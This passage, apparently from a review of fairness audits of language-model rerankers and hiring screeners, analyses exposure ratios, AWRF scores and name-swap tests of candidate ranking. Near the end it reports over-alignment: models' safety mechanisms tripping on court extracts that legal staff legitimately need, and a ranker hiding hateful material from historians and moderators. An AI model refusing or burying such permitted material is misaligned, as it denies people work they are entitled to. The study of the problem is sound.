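Suppose 100 women and 100 men start in random order, and a model always puts women first. Four women would take the top four places, and the order of the others would hardly change. The exposure ratio would be about 1.12, or about 0.90 if the model always put men first. By comparison, GPT-4's ratio of 0.93 for location in 2022 could reflect a strong preference for Europeans. The calculation is only a guide, because Wang and colleagues do not give the size of each group or the order in which the models received the articles.

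The researchers also tried larger windows with Mistral-7b in the gender test. With a window of 20 and a step of 10, the ratio was 0.96 instead of 0.99. They saw no significant difference and kept the small window to save memory.

### When the prompt names the user's group

To check whether results depend on who is searching, Wang and colleagues added a word such as "female" or "European" before "WikiProject coordinators" in the prompt. The table shows the ratios of women's exposure to men's.

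| Ranker | No group named | "Male" | "Female" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.22 |
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.26 |
| Llama2-13b | 1.03 | 0.97 | 1.26 |
| Mistral-7b | 0.99 | 0.94 | 1.49 |
| MonoT5 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.94 |
| MonoBERT | 0.96 | 0.81 | 1.75 |

All six rankers gave women more exposure when the prompt contained "female" and less when it contained "male", so none met the standard that results should not depend on the searcher's gender.

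It is less clear that the models' rankings reflected assumptions about what women want to read. The phrase "the female WikiProject coordinators" could imply that the project is about women. The two older rerankers, which mainly match a query to a text, shifted their rankings more than the language models did. Word matching may explain much of their shift, because a biography of a woman is more likely to contain words related to "female".

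The location results also suggest word matching. In the 2022 data, the share of relevant articles in MonoT5's top 20 fell from 21% to 2% when the prompt named non-European users and rose to 28% when it named European users. Such a large drop would be easier to explain if MonoT5 treated the unusual term "non-European" as part of the topic than if it was responding to the users' origin. The term made little difference to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2022, with ratios of 0.94 for both, compared with 0.93 under the neutral prompt.

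The size of the groups may explain why "female" had a larger effect than "male". If 20 of the 200 candidates were women, always putting women first would raise the ratio to about 1.58 with the small window, while always putting men first would lower it only to about 0.94. Equally strong preferences can therefore produce a large rise and a small fall. The language models' ratios all lie between those two limits.

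### Pairs of articles

In a second test, Wang and colleagues gave the language models two titles at a time, one from each group, and asked for the more relevant one. Both articles were relevant to the query, or neither was. A pairwise ratio above 1 means the model put women first more often than men. The "changed" columns show the share of pairs left after subtracting the two published shares, woman first and man first, from 100%.

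| Model | Whole-list ratio | Relevant pairs | Changed | Irrelevant pairs | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 1.02 | 51% | 1.66 | 52% |
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 52% | 1.44 | 50% |
| Mistral-7b | 0.99 | 0.42 | 66% | 0.87 | 75% |
| Llama2-13b | 1.03 | 1.87 | 65% | 3.16 | 62% |

The ratios run from 0.42, which favours men, to 3.16, which favours women. Most are above 1, so these models did not generally rank women lower. For location, the ratios for relevant pairs ranged from 0.96 to 1.80, and all but one favoured non-Europeans. The ratios for irrelevant pairs ranged from 0.65 to 1.10. In the 2022 data, Llama2-13b favoured non-Europeans in relevant pairs (1.51) and Europeans in irrelevant ones (0.67).

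The model probably changed its answer in the remaining pairs, but this is an inference. The two shares would add up to 1 if they counted every answer, but they add up to between 0.25 and 0.67 across the three datasets. The paper also discusses a chart of the same shares in terms of "consistent responses" to the two orders of each pair. The shares therefore probably count only pairs in which the model chose the same article both times, although some of the missing answers may have been unusable.

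If this reading is right, GPT-3.5's ratio of 1.02 is weak evidence of fairness. A model that chose at random would pick the woman twice in 25% of pairs, pick the man twice in 25%, and change its answer in the other 50%. For relevant pairs, GPT-3.5's figures were 24.5%, 24.1% and 51%. It may have been choosing at random because the titles contained too little information. Mistral-7b and Llama2-13b changed their answers more often than a random choice would, which suggests that they often chose an article because of its position in the prompt.

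Leaving out the changed answers also makes preferences look larger. Suppose a model picks the woman 56% of the time and its two answers are independent. It will pick her twice in 31% of pairs and the man twice in 19%, a ratio of 1.6, compared with 1.3 for its individual choices. For Llama2-13b and irrelevant pairs, dividing the changed answers equally between the groups lowers the ratio from 3.16 to 1.50, which still favors women.

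### Why lists and pairs disagree

Wang and colleagues conclude that the pairwise test found deeper biases that did not show in the whole lists. This may be partly true, but the two tests also differ in ways that would produce different ratios from the same preferences. The pairwise ratio counts only cases where the model made a stable choice. The exposure ratio averages over 200 places, and with a window of five the model had little influence on most of them.

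Preferences can also cancel out within a list. Llama2-13b had opposite preferences for relevant and irrelevant articles in the 2022 location test, which may have contributed to its whole-list ratio of 0.96. Cancellation cannot explain its gender results, because it preferred women in both kinds of pairs and still had a whole-list ratio of 1.03. The small window is a more likely cause of that result.

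Each pair contains articles with the same relevance label, so a preference for one group is easier to detect. To rank a whole list, the model must also put relevant articles above irrelevant ones, and any difference in relevance between the groups affects the exposure ratio.

The ratios near 1 are therefore weak evidence that the models ranked fairly. A better test would build a whole list from the pairwise choices, give the model the article text and repeat the process from several random starting orders.

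### Reasoning and non-reasoning rerankers

In March 2026, Samuel and colleagues published a newer audit that tested whether rerankers that reason before judging a document are fairer than those that do not. They compared three models that they classed as reasoning rerankers (Rank1, ReasonRank and Qwen3-Reranker) with three others (RankZephyr, RankLLaMA and MonoT5). All have 7 or 8 billion parameters except MonoT5, which has 0.3 billion. The comparison is imperfect because the paper describes Qwen3-Reranker as scoring a query and a document together and does not mention any written reasoning.

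The audit used the 2022 collection and, unlike the earlier audit, started from real searches. BM25 produced two candidate pools, one from the original keywords and one from queries that GPT-4o-mini had rewritten in ordinary language. For example, "Sailing, ocean, sailboat, paddle" became "basic overview of sailing and types of sailboats". The other two pools came from an embedding model and from a combination of both searches. Each reranker reordered the top 500 articles, and Samuel and colleagues scored the top ten.

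Accuracy varied widely, but fairness, measured by AWRF, hardly changed. With the original keywords, BM25 had an nDCG of 0.247, and reranking with RankZephyr raised it to 0.567. Rewriting the queries raised BM25's nDCG to 0.540 without RankZephyr. AWRF was 0.338 for BM25 with keywords, 0.333 after RankZephyr and 0.336 for BM25 with rewritten queries.

Samuel and colleagues also gave the rerankers an artificial "oracle" list with many relevant articles at the top and an nDCG of 0.886. Two of the rerankers then reached a perfect nDCG of 1.000, but AWRF stayed between 0.345 and 0.353. The researchers conclude that reasoning neither improves nor harms fairness and that rerankers preserve the fairness of the list they receive.

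### How far the scores could have moved

The conclusion about preserving fairness rests on an equivalence test, which checks whether a difference is smaller than a margin the researchers choose. An ordinary significance test, by contrast, can fail to find a difference simply because there is too little data. Samuel and colleagues chose a margin of 0.05 for AWRF, but all the average scores in their study, including those of the first searches and the oracle list, lie between 0.333 and 0.353, a spread of 0.02. With enough queries, the test would therefore count even the least fair and the fairest of these rankings as equivalent.

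A difference of 0.05 is not trivial for this score. Ekstrand and colleagues reported AWRF values from 0.44 to 0.52 for 27 runs in the 2022 competition, some of which were designed to be fair, and 0.05 is more than half of that range. But the two sets of scores are not directly comparable, because the competition scored 500 articles per query.

The combined score has more than 11 million combinations of attributes, so it is also a poor way to detect gender bias in a list of ten. Ten men who differ in region or occupation fall into ten separate combinations, and so do five men and five women. If the target gives the male and female versions of each combination the same weight, both lists get the same AWRF. A reranker could therefore remove every woman from the top ten without lowering the score.

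AWRF can vary a lot between runs when there are fewer combinations of groups. The 2021 competition combined continent and gender into 32 groups, including those for missing labels. Two of its runs had almost the same nDCG, about 0.21, but their AWRF scores were 0.83 and 0.64. *Modeling Ranking Properties with In-Context Learning* (Sinhababu, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) reports fairness gains of up to 20.6% when the prompt for a language model reranker included an example of a balanced ranking.

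The candidate pool also limits a reranker, which may preserve an imbalance because the pool offers no alternative. The large gains in accuracy show that the pools of 500 left room for different choices. But Samuel and colleagues do not report which groups the pools contained, so we cannot tell from their results whether a reranker ignored suitable articles or never received them.

Averages may also hide changes for single queries. In the sailing example, BM25's top ten was mostly American. Rank1's top ten included boats from Indonesia, Palau and Portugal, and only three were purely American, with a fourth listed as British and American.

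### Gender and geography considered separately

Samuel and colleagues also published separate results for eight attributes, using the oracle list. These are more informative about gender than the combined score, but they are M1 scores, which mix fairness with relevance.

Dividing M1 by nDCG gives only an estimate of AWRF, because the published scores are averages over queries. For the combined score, where the true AWRF is known, the estimate is within about 0.003 of it. The table gives estimates for gender and for the region an article is about.

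| Ranking | nDCG | M1, gender | Estimated AWRF, gender | M1, region | Estimated AWRF, region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle list before reranking | 0.886 | 0.868 | 0.98 | 0.761 | 0.86 |
| RankLLaMA | 0.825 | 0.808 | 0.98 | 0.722 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3-Reranker | 0.923 | 0.891 | 0.97 | 0.800 | 0.87 |
| Rank1 | 0.996 | 0.936 | 0.94 | 0.829 | 0.83 |
| RankZephyr | 0.972 | 0.901 | 0.93 | 0.801 | 0.82 |
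| ReasonRank | 1.000 | 0.926 | 0.93 | 0.820 | 0.82 |
| MonoT5 | 1.000 | 0.901 | 0.90 | 0.827 | 0.83 |

RankLLaMA has the lowest M1 for gender, but only because it put more irrelevant articles in the top ten. Its estimated AWRF is as high as the original list's. MonoT5 has a higher M1 than the original list, but its AWRF is about 0.08 lower, which is more than the margin of 0.05. Five of the six rerankers appear to have made the top ten less fair by gender, so the conclusion that rerankers leave fairness unchanged does not seem to hold for gender.

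AWRF doesn't indicate direction, so the drop could mean less exposure for women or for men, and it may not come from a preference for either. In the sailing example, five of the ten articles on the oracle list are about people, while Rank1's top ten has none. It is reasonable to rank boats above sailors for a query about types of sailboat, although WikiProject volunteers had tagged both as relevant. If a top ten contains only one or two biographies, one person's gender can change the score considerably.

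The estimates also weaken the paper's observation that reasoning rerankers were slightly fairer on individual attributes. For gender, the two listwise models, ReasonRank and RankZephyr, are practically equal. Rank1 scores higher than MonoT5, but RankLLaMA scores at least as high as Qwen3-Reranker.

Region has the lowest score of the eight attributes for every reranker, with or without the correction for relevance. Samuel and colleagues suggest that articles often do not mention where their subject comes from, so a model that reads only the text cannot take region into account. This is plausible, but the oracle list had a low region score before any model reordered it.

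The target partly explains the low score. For each region, it is halfway between the region's share of the relevant articles and its share of the world's population. In the population figures the track used in 2021, Asia has 60% of the world's people and Northern America has 5%. If 70% of the relevant articles on a topic were about Northern America, the target for that region would be about 38%, and a ranker with no regional preference would miss it by a wide margin. The low score shows that readers see little of most of the world, but it is not good evidence that the rerankers discriminate against those regions.

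Neither audit tested the largest commercial models of late 2026 or the new decision models. Both used only English Wikipedia, and models may have memorized its articles during training.

### Other attributes and other collections

Group labels are harder to obtain for ordinary web pages, which have no equivalent of Wikidata. Mousavian and colleagues paid crowdworkers to label the top results for 20 queries from each of two sets. One set is the 1,765 queries that mention no gender, and the other covers topics where biased results could reinforce gender norms. For the 20 queries from the first set, male and female passages differed by 3.5% of total exposure under BM25 and by 0.9% under a BERT reranker. For the 20 from the second, the gap was 5.4% for BM25, 4.0% for BERT and 7.1% for the smaller TinyBERT. With so few queries, these differences could be due to chance, and none of the rerankers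 was an instruction-tuned language model.

The language of a document can also affect its rank. In *All Languages Matter*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2026) searched Wikipedia in 13 languages for answers to about 2,700 questions, each translated into all 13. An embedding model picked 50 passages, and a reranker chose the best five. The two rerankers featured in the analysis, BGE-Reranker and a small version of Qwen3-Reranker, mostly chose passages in English or in the language of the question. The paper gives this share for BGE-Reranker as more than 70% in one place and around 60% in another.

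A high share does not prove bias, because English Wikipedia is larger and may have better answers. To check this, the researchers grouped the 50 candidates by language, had a language model answer each question from one language's passages at a time, and kept the best answer. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the answering model, the average score rose from 48.9 to 63.6 out of 100. The best answers came from many languages, so the rerankers had passed over useful passages.

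The size of this gain is misleading, however, because the method tries several answers and uses the known correct answer to choose among them, which would raise the score even if the reranker had no language preference. The paper also does not compare the languages of the chosen passages with those of the 50 candidates, so the embedding model may have caused part of the imbalance. Few studies of language bias cover rerankers, and *LAMAR* (2026) notes that most deal with the first search or the final answer.

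Some work also examines political leaning. *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (2026) used a language model to rerank videos for invented users who had watched only one side of a political topic. The prompt asked for personalised results and did not mention politics. For users with a strongly right-wing history, strongly right-wing videos about immigration scored 0.80 to 0.89, where higher scores mean higher positions in the ranking. Strongly left-wing videos scored 0.25 to 0.49 for these users across the three topics tested. Users with a left-wing history saw a similar pattern in reverse.

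All the videos in each test covered the same topic, so the model must have responded to their political leaning. This recommendation system has a record of what each user has watched, which an ordinary search engine may not have. A search engine that personalises its results could also show people mostly their own side, even if nobody asked it to consider politics.

Other attributes have labelled data, but language models have had little or no auditing on them. Sinhababu and colleagues used Touché, a collection of arguments labelled as for or against a proposition, which can be used to check whether one side gets more exposure. *Who Benefits from RAG?* (2026) used the 2022 track's labels for popularity, topic age, article age and alphabetical order to study generated answers. The TREC collections have no labels for religion, sexuality, culture or race. Ekstrand and colleagues explain that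 these attributes are generally harder to label or to connect to a clear fairness goal, and that the attributes they chose are not necessarily the most important.

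## Tests that change only a name or a group label

A ranker may place women's biographies below men's in a natural collection for many reasons. The women's articles may be shorter, for example, or answer the query less well. A counterfactual test rules out such reasons by giving the ranker the same text twice with one cue changed. A researcher could take the biography of one agronomist, call the subject Anna in one copy and Martin in the other, and rank each copy against the same nine competitors. If Martin comes third and Anna seventh, the name and matching pronouns caused the difference, unless the ranker gives varying answers to identical prompts.

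The test requires no relevance labels, because both copies of the document answer the query equally well. It also requires no target for how much exposure each group should get. A researcher can also test whether the searcher's identity affects the ranking by keeping the query and documents the same and changing only what the prompt reveals about the searcher.

A counterfactual test misses some causes of unfair results. A ranker that ignores names will still return few women if the candidate pool contains few. It may also mark down candidates for something more common among women, such as a career break, and a test that changes only the name would not detect this.

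Names are imperfect cues to gender or race because they also suggest age, class and nationality. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which the number of pieces a model splits a name into affected the result. A careful test therefore repeats some prompts unchanged and swaps some names within the same group, to measure how much the answers vary when the group stays the same.

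### When the searcher's name changes

Wang and colleagues specified the searcher's gender by writing "female" or "male" into the prompt, but a search company is more likely to have a user's name or email address. In *A Study of Implicit Ranking Unfairness in Large Language Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues tested whether a name alone can change a ranking. Their prompt listed a user's past choices and asked the model to rank new items for that user. They described the user with either a label, such as "male" or "Black", or a first name, such as Jack, Emily or Deshawn, and kept the rest of the prompt the same. They had more than 1,000 names for each gender.

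The items were news articles from MIND, a record of clicks on Microsoft's news service, and job advertisements from a CareerBuilder dataset covering 321,235 people who applied for jobs in 2012. The models were several versions of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, all now outdated. The task was closer to recommendation than to search because the models received a person's history instead of a typed query.

Names alone changed which topics the models ranked highly. Men's names led to more political news, and women's names to more news about life, health, art and sport. In the job data, men's names led to more service jobs and women's names to more medical ones. Names associated with Black people led to more service jobs and fewer jobs in education. Email addresses from universities on different continents also changed which news the models ranked highly.

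The researchers then simulated users who always opened the first result, and they added that result to the user's history for the next round. The difference between men and women grew over the rounds, but the men ended up with more art news than the women. This is the opposite of the single-round result, and the paper does not explain why.

To measure the size of the effect, Xu and colleagues computed nDCG separately for each group, counting the items that people had really chosen as relevant. They then took the average distance of the groups from their common mean:

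U = (1 / number of groups) × Σ |group's nDCG − mean nDCG of all groups|

For two groups, U is half the gap between them. For ChatGPT with names, the reported U values for news were 0.203 for gender, 0.319 for race and 0.711 for continent. For jobs, they were 0.220, 0.479 and 0.798.

Some of these values cannot be right as printed, because U cannot exceed 0.44 for the three racial groups or 0.48 for the five continents if nDCG runs from 0 to 1. The researchers may not have divided by the number of groups, but the absolute sizes are unreliable either way. U is also more lenient than the paper's own standard of an unchanged list, because two users can get very different lists with the same nDCG.

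Comparisons that use the same formula are more informative. For gender and race, names produced two to four times as much unfairness as explicit labels. For continent, the amounts were similar. A company that removes gender and race from its prompts but leaves in the user's name may therefore still get unfair results.

The researchers explain this by arguing that models learn in pretraining which names belong to which groups. In Llama 2, the numbers that represent a name are closer to those for the matching group word. A small classifier could also often guess the group from the items a model had ranked for a name. For gender, it was right in 55% to 92% of cases, compared with 50% for random guessing. The researchers treat this as evidence that models infer gender from names, but the classifier's input was the ranked items, so its accuracy mainly shows that the name affected the ranking.

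Another possible cause is the behaviour of past users, which ordinary recommendation systems learn from. The researchers trained two such systems and found less unfairness than in ChatGPT. For gender, the higher of the two systems' unfairness scores was 0.104 for news and 0.137 for jobs. They conclude that past behaviour is not the main cause, although they say in their introduction that it is. The comparison is weak because neither dataset records gender or race, so the researchers had to guess them from the items people had chosen. Wrong guesses could make the ordinary systems look fairer than they are.

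The explanation also doesn't account for why explicit group labels had a smaller effect than names. If a name matters only because it hints at a group, naming the group should have at least as large an effect. Perhaps safety training has made models cautious about explicit labels, or names carry further associations with class, particular countries or famous people. The researchers tested neither possibility.

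### Candidates accepted one at a time

In candidate search, the job advertisement is the query and the résumés are the documents. The name test comes from labour economics, where researchers send employers matched applications with different names. In a 2004 experiment in Boston and Chicago, applications with typically White names got 50% more callbacks than those with typically Black names.

For *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) took 6,007 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and invented pairs of candidates with the same education and work history but different names. Each language model acted as the employer, looking at one candidate at a time and answering "yes" or "no" to whether it would offer a telephone interview. Each model judged about 24,000 pairs to test for racial bias and 48,000 to test for gender bias.

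GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, accepted men 1.92 percentage points more often than women. Of the other twelve models in the gender test, ten favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points, and two showed no clear gap. In the race test, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White names by 2.12 points. Of the other thirteen models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap. Three of the smallest gaps, two for race and one for gender, would not be significant after a strict correction for the number of models tested.

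The table gives results for seven of the models. The "changed" columns show the share of pairs in which the two candidates received different decisions, calculated from the published counts.

| Model | Gender gap (points) | Changed | Race gap (points) | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 1.92 for men | 5.4% | 2.12 for White names | 5.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.80 for women | 10.5% | no clear gap | 9.5% |
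| GPT-4o-mini | 1.85 for women | 4.3% | 0.61 for Black names | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 for women | 13.7% | 3.01 for Black names | 15.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | no clear gap | 7.8% | 0.37 for Black names | 8.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2.12 for women | 10.4% | 1.04 for Black names | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | no clear gap | 7.1% | no clear gap | 7.4% |

Gao and colleagues describe a reversal between model generations and suggest that later training to make models safer caused it. The newer models clearly do not share GPT-3.5-turbo's preferences, but one model is little evidence about 2023 models in general.

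Changing the name can also alter many decisions and still leave a gap near zero. GPT-5.4-mini showed no clear preference by race, yet its decision changed with the name in more pairs than GPT-3.5-turbo's did. The changes favored each group about equally often, so they cancelled out on average, but an applicant could still lose an interview because of a name. Some of these changes might have nothing to do with race or gender. Gao and colleagues did not compare two names from the same group, so it is unclear how many decisions any new name would have changed.

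Another reason for doubt is that GPT-oss-120b accepted 13% of candidates in the race test and 45% in the gender test, although both tests used the same prompt and the same kind of candidates. The paper does not explain this difference, which is far larger than any gap between groups.

### How the task affects the direction of bias

GPT-4o-mini accepted women more often in that test, but it assigned men higher salaries in a study by Keita and colleagues. They gave five models 2,484 anonymous résumés from a public dataset, each in twelve versions, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. The models estimated a salary, suggested jobs and wrote a short recommendation. Every model's average salary estimate was higher for the male versions, by 1.0% to 2.8%. The difference was $899 when GPT-4o-mini acted as an ordinary recruiter.

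However, the versions also described men with words such as "decisive" and women with words such as "empathetic", because people often describe candidates this way. To separate the effect of these words from that of gender, Keita and colleagues used the same descriptive words in both versions of 300 résumés and changed only the name, title and pronouns. The male version then got a clearly higher salary from three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but from only one of four acting as a senior expert. Where the difference was clear, it was about a third to three fifths of the original gap.

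The results on race were less consistent. In a check of 504 versions, the models almost always recognised the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic candidates, but only 48% of the Native American candidates and 8% of the White ones. In the other cases, they mostly answered that they could not tell. A test can miss a bias if the model does not recognise the cue.

In a Japanese test, *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), four of five models gave candidates with women's names clearly higher scores than equally qualified candidates with men's names, and the fifth, Llama 3.3 70B, showed no clear preference. Gemini 2.5 Flash had one of the stronger preferences for women but had no gender gap in the American test, so a result from one country and task may not apply to another.

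The wording of the job advertisement also affects scores. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, asked six small models to rate from 1 to 10 how well a job suited a candidate. The candidates were identical except for an explicit gender or race label. Words such as "competitive" and "dominant" in the advertisement lowered the scores for women, with an effect size of 0.31 on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means the two sets of scores do not overlap. Phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" lowered the scores of non-White candidates much more, with effect sizes of 0.65 to 0.76.

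In the main gender experiment, the job titles changed along with the wording. Advertisements with "competitive" language were for jobs such as regional director, and the others were for jobs such as patient care coordinator, so job stereotypes may explain part of the effect. The race experiment kept the titles the same, which makes its larger effect more convincing. An audit that uses only neutral advertisements could miss both effects.

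### Whether the models can judge a résumé at all

*Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) compared résumés with and without a name. It tested 13 model versions on eight free platforms, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Each model scored one résumé at a time from 1 to 100. The three résumés were a strong one for a director of finance, a good one for a human resources (HR) manager and a weak one for a senior post in fraud prevention. The names suggested Black, Hispanic or White women and men, and the control version had "Name Redacted" in place of a name.

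Some models scored a résumé differently when it had any name at all. Claude Sonnet 4 scored the finance and HR résumés 3 to 6 points higher with a name. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the weak résumé lower with a name, by 8.3 points for White women and up to 23.8 for Hispanic women. Because the penalty was unequal, it could change the order of the named candidates. No group was at a disadvantage in every test. For the HR job, Mistral's Medium 3 scored White men 6.3 points lower with a name and Hispanic women only 1.4 points lower. Each combination of gender and ethnic group had only three first names, so one unusual name could noticeably affect a result.

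Grok 3 looked fair on the finance and HR résumés, where all six groups got the same average score as the nameless version. Webster then had the models score the nameless résumés against the wrong jobs, to check whether they could tell a suitable candidate from an unsuitable one. For the HR job, GPT-4o gave the HR résumé 83, the fraud résumé 61 and the finance résumé 24, while Grok 3 gave them 92, 92 and 89.

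Another test used two résumés from service-industry workers applying to be director of finance. One was well written, and the other was full of financial terms used in ways that made no sense, such as a claim to have overheard conversations about working capital. Grok 3 scored the well-written résumé 15 and the other 92, and Mistral's Magistral scored them 10 and 89.5. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave both résumés low scores.

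Grok 3's equal scores are therefore poor evidence of fairness. If a model gives nearly everyone 92, most candidates tie, and their order depends on how the system breaks the ties. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the opposite problem. The financial terms did not mislead it, but it penalised candidates heavily for their names. Webster recommends testing a model for both competence and bias before an employer uses it.

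### Candidates in a ranked list

Few of these name tests produce a ranking of candidates. Wilson and Caliskan (2024) produced one by using embedding models to match résumés to jobs, and Kitahara and Yamaguchi report that White-associated names came out ahead in 85% of comparisons. Keita and colleagues cite another such test, in which GPT-4 ranked a résumé lower after researchers added disability-related awards.

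Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, developed a ranking test for the software with which recruiters collect and sort applications. Most of them work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup. They demonstrated it on made-up data for five jobs with 100 candidates each. The process has four steps:

1. A language model writes a résumé with no name, age or other personal details.
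2. It makes a neutral version and nine variants that change details such as gender, age, home, languages and disability.
3. A language model extracts the role, skills, education and similar facts from every version.
4. An embedding model compares these facts with the job description, and the system sorts the candidates by similarity.

The ranker was an embedding model, not an instruction-tuned one. The average score for a variant changed by at most 0.0074 on a scale from 0 to 1, but candidates moved by an average of 4.3 to 5.3 places in a list of 100, and 8% to 16% of those in the top ten fell below it. The extracted text had no field for name, age or gender, so much of the personal information probably never reached the ranker.

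The test has a serious flaw, because it ranks candidates only against others with the same variant. If the ranker lowered every older woman's score by the same amount, a list of 100 older women would stay in the same order and the test would detect no movement. The movement it did detect shows that the added details affected some candidates more than others, but not whether older women would lose places to younger men in a real list.

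The study's use of a legal benchmark has the same flaw. Under the four-fifths rule in US employment guidelines, a selection process is suspect if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of another's. Yashwant and colleagues applied this threshold to the share of top-ten candidates who stayed in the top ten, and all nine variants passed. But the rule compares how often each group is selected, and here that rate was always ten out of 100. A better test would put one changed résumé among unchanged competitors, as in the example of Anna and Martin.

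It is also hard to say which personal detail caused the movement, because the variant with the most movement described an older woman with a disability, while the neutral version described a young man without one.

The table shows what each test in this section asked the model to do.

| Study | What the test changed | What the model returned | Does it rank candidates? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Searcher's name or group label | An order of news or jobs | No, it ranks items for a user |
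| Gao and colleagues | Candidate's name | Yes or no | No |
| Keita and colleagues | Name, pronouns, affiliations and descriptive words | Salary, suggested jobs and a recommendation | No |
| *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* | Candidate's name | A score | No |
| Kitahara and Yamaguchi | Candidate's group label and the wording of the job advertisement | A score from 1 to 10 | No |
| Webster | Candidate's name, or no name | A score from 1 to 100 | No |
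| Yashwant and colleagues | Several personal details at once | A similarity score used for sorting | Yes, with an embedding model |

An employer could rank candidates by sorting their scores or, if the model gives yes-or-no answers, by sorting the probability of "yes". The bias might then be similar to that in the scoring tests. But a listwise ranker processes many candidates at once, and its ranking may depend on who else is on the list and where each person appears in the prompt, which can't be tested by scoring people one at a time.

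### Why small gaps matter in a ranking

A small difference in scores can have a much larger effect at the top of a ranking than in the middle. Suppose 5,000 women and 5,000 equally qualified men apply for a job. The model's scores within each group are normally distributed with the same spread, but the model raises every woman's score by 0.1 standard deviations. The table shows how many women and men would reach the top on average.

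| Places | Women | Men | Extra places for women | Men's selection rate / women's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5,000 (half) | 2,600 | 2,400 | 8% | 0.92 |
| Top 1,000 (10%) | 544 | 456 | 19% | 0.84 |
| Top 100 (1%) | 56.6 | 43.4 | 30% | 0.77 |
| Top 10 (0.1%) | 5.8 | 4.2 | 40% | 0.71 |

The gap grows because high scores are rare. When the cutoff is near the average, most of the women who pass it would have passed without the extra points. When it is very high, few people qualify, and many others fall just short and need only a few extra points to pass. The same model would pass the four-fifths rule if the employer interviewed 1,000 people but fail it if the employer interviewed 100.

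The percentage-point gap in a yes-or-no test may not show how large the underlying shift in scores is. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 91% of candidates, so most were far above its cutoff and a change in score would rarely have changed the decision. Claude 3 Haiku accepted 25%. If both models' answers came from normally distributed scores, GPT-3.5-turbo's gap of 1.92 points would correspond to a shift of about 0.12 standard deviations, and Claude 3 Haiku's gap of 5.80 points to about 0.18. A shift of 0.18 would give women about 60% more places than men in the top 1%. These estimates are rough because the spread in scores includes differences between jobs as well as between candidates for the same job.

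Published effect sizes do not always fit this calculation either. The Japanese study reports an average effect of 0.22, but it divides the difference in scores by how much that difference varied from pair to pair, whereas the calculation above uses the spread of scores across all candidates. Whole-number scores also produce many ties, so a small preference for one group may matter less than how the system orders tied candidates.

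### Hiring systems in use

Evidence from hiring systems in use is of little help in judging language models. In the American lawsuit Mobley v. Workday, Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's screening software blocked him from more than 100 jobs (Hale, 2026, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*). One rejection came late at night, less than an hour after he had applied (Cooley, 2024, *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability*). In June 2026 a judge refused to dismiss discrimination claims against the company, which lets them go ahead but does not decide whether they are true (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) describes the products as AI and machine-learning tools that may score, rank or recommend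 applicants. None of these accounts identifies the ranker as a language model, and Mobley's applications go back to 2017, before instruction-tuned models existed. Webster also cites a study of about 400,000 candidates by employees of a hiring platform. Women's selection rate was 98% of men's, and Black candidates' was 93% of White candidates'. The platform built a separate assessment model for each job and adjusted it for fairness, so the results do not show how a general language model would rank the same people.

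## Whether rankers and judges mark down hateful text

A ranker that pushed all offensive text down would fail people who need to read it. A historian of prejudice may need the pamphlet against women farmers, moderators search for hateful posts to remove them, and court staff have to read descriptions of sexual violence. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) used 648 extracts from public court documents that contained obscene, sexual or violent words. Such extracts can trigger a language model's safety mechanisms even though the people working with them have legitimate reasons to do so.

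Google handles the problem by having its human raters judge relevance and harm separately. Its *General Guidelines* (2025) describe a Page Quality rating, which ignores the query, and a Needs Met rating, which depends on it. A page that promotes hatred of a group always gets the lowest quality rating. It also fails to meet the searcher's needs if they are clearly not looking for such content. Hateful results are appropriate only if the query is clearly a request for them and has no other reasonable interpretation. Under this rule, neither "Agriculture" nor "women farmers" would justify showing the pamphlet.

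The setting of a text also matters. Google exempts news, education and historical documents that record the beliefs of their time, such as a documentary with speeches by Nazi leaders. The pamphlet might therefore be acceptable in an archive but would count as hateful on a campaign site. Raters can also flag a result as upsetting or offensive, again regardless of the query. When Google introduced this flag in 2017, Search Engine Land reported that raters were to apply it to a Holocaust-denial page but not to a History Channel page on the same subject. Google uses the ratings to evaluate and improve its search engine, not to demote pages directly.

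A relevance judge that returns one grade from 0 to 3 cannot express this distinction. A 0 for the pamphlet could mean that the text is off topic or that it is hateful, and a ranker trained on such grades may learn to hide the pamphlet from the historian too. This trade-off also arises in image search. The retrained model in *ShieldCLIP* (2026) reduced the share of harmful images returned for unsafe text queries from 95.2% to 3.5% on one test set and from 90.9% to 14.4% on another. It returns harmless images instead, which would protect most users but make the model nearly useless to a moderator searching for violent images.

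### Hateful and random sentences compared

Tamber and Lin ran the most direct test of whether relevance models mark down hateful text. They took web passages that answered a query and made two versions of each, adding an unrelated sentence that was hateful in one version and came from a random web passage in the other. A passage about crop rotation, for example, might gain a sentence about mortgage rates or one that demeans a religious group. The hateful sentences came from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements, and they used only those that people or classifiers had labelled toxic. They matched the two sets of sentences for length.

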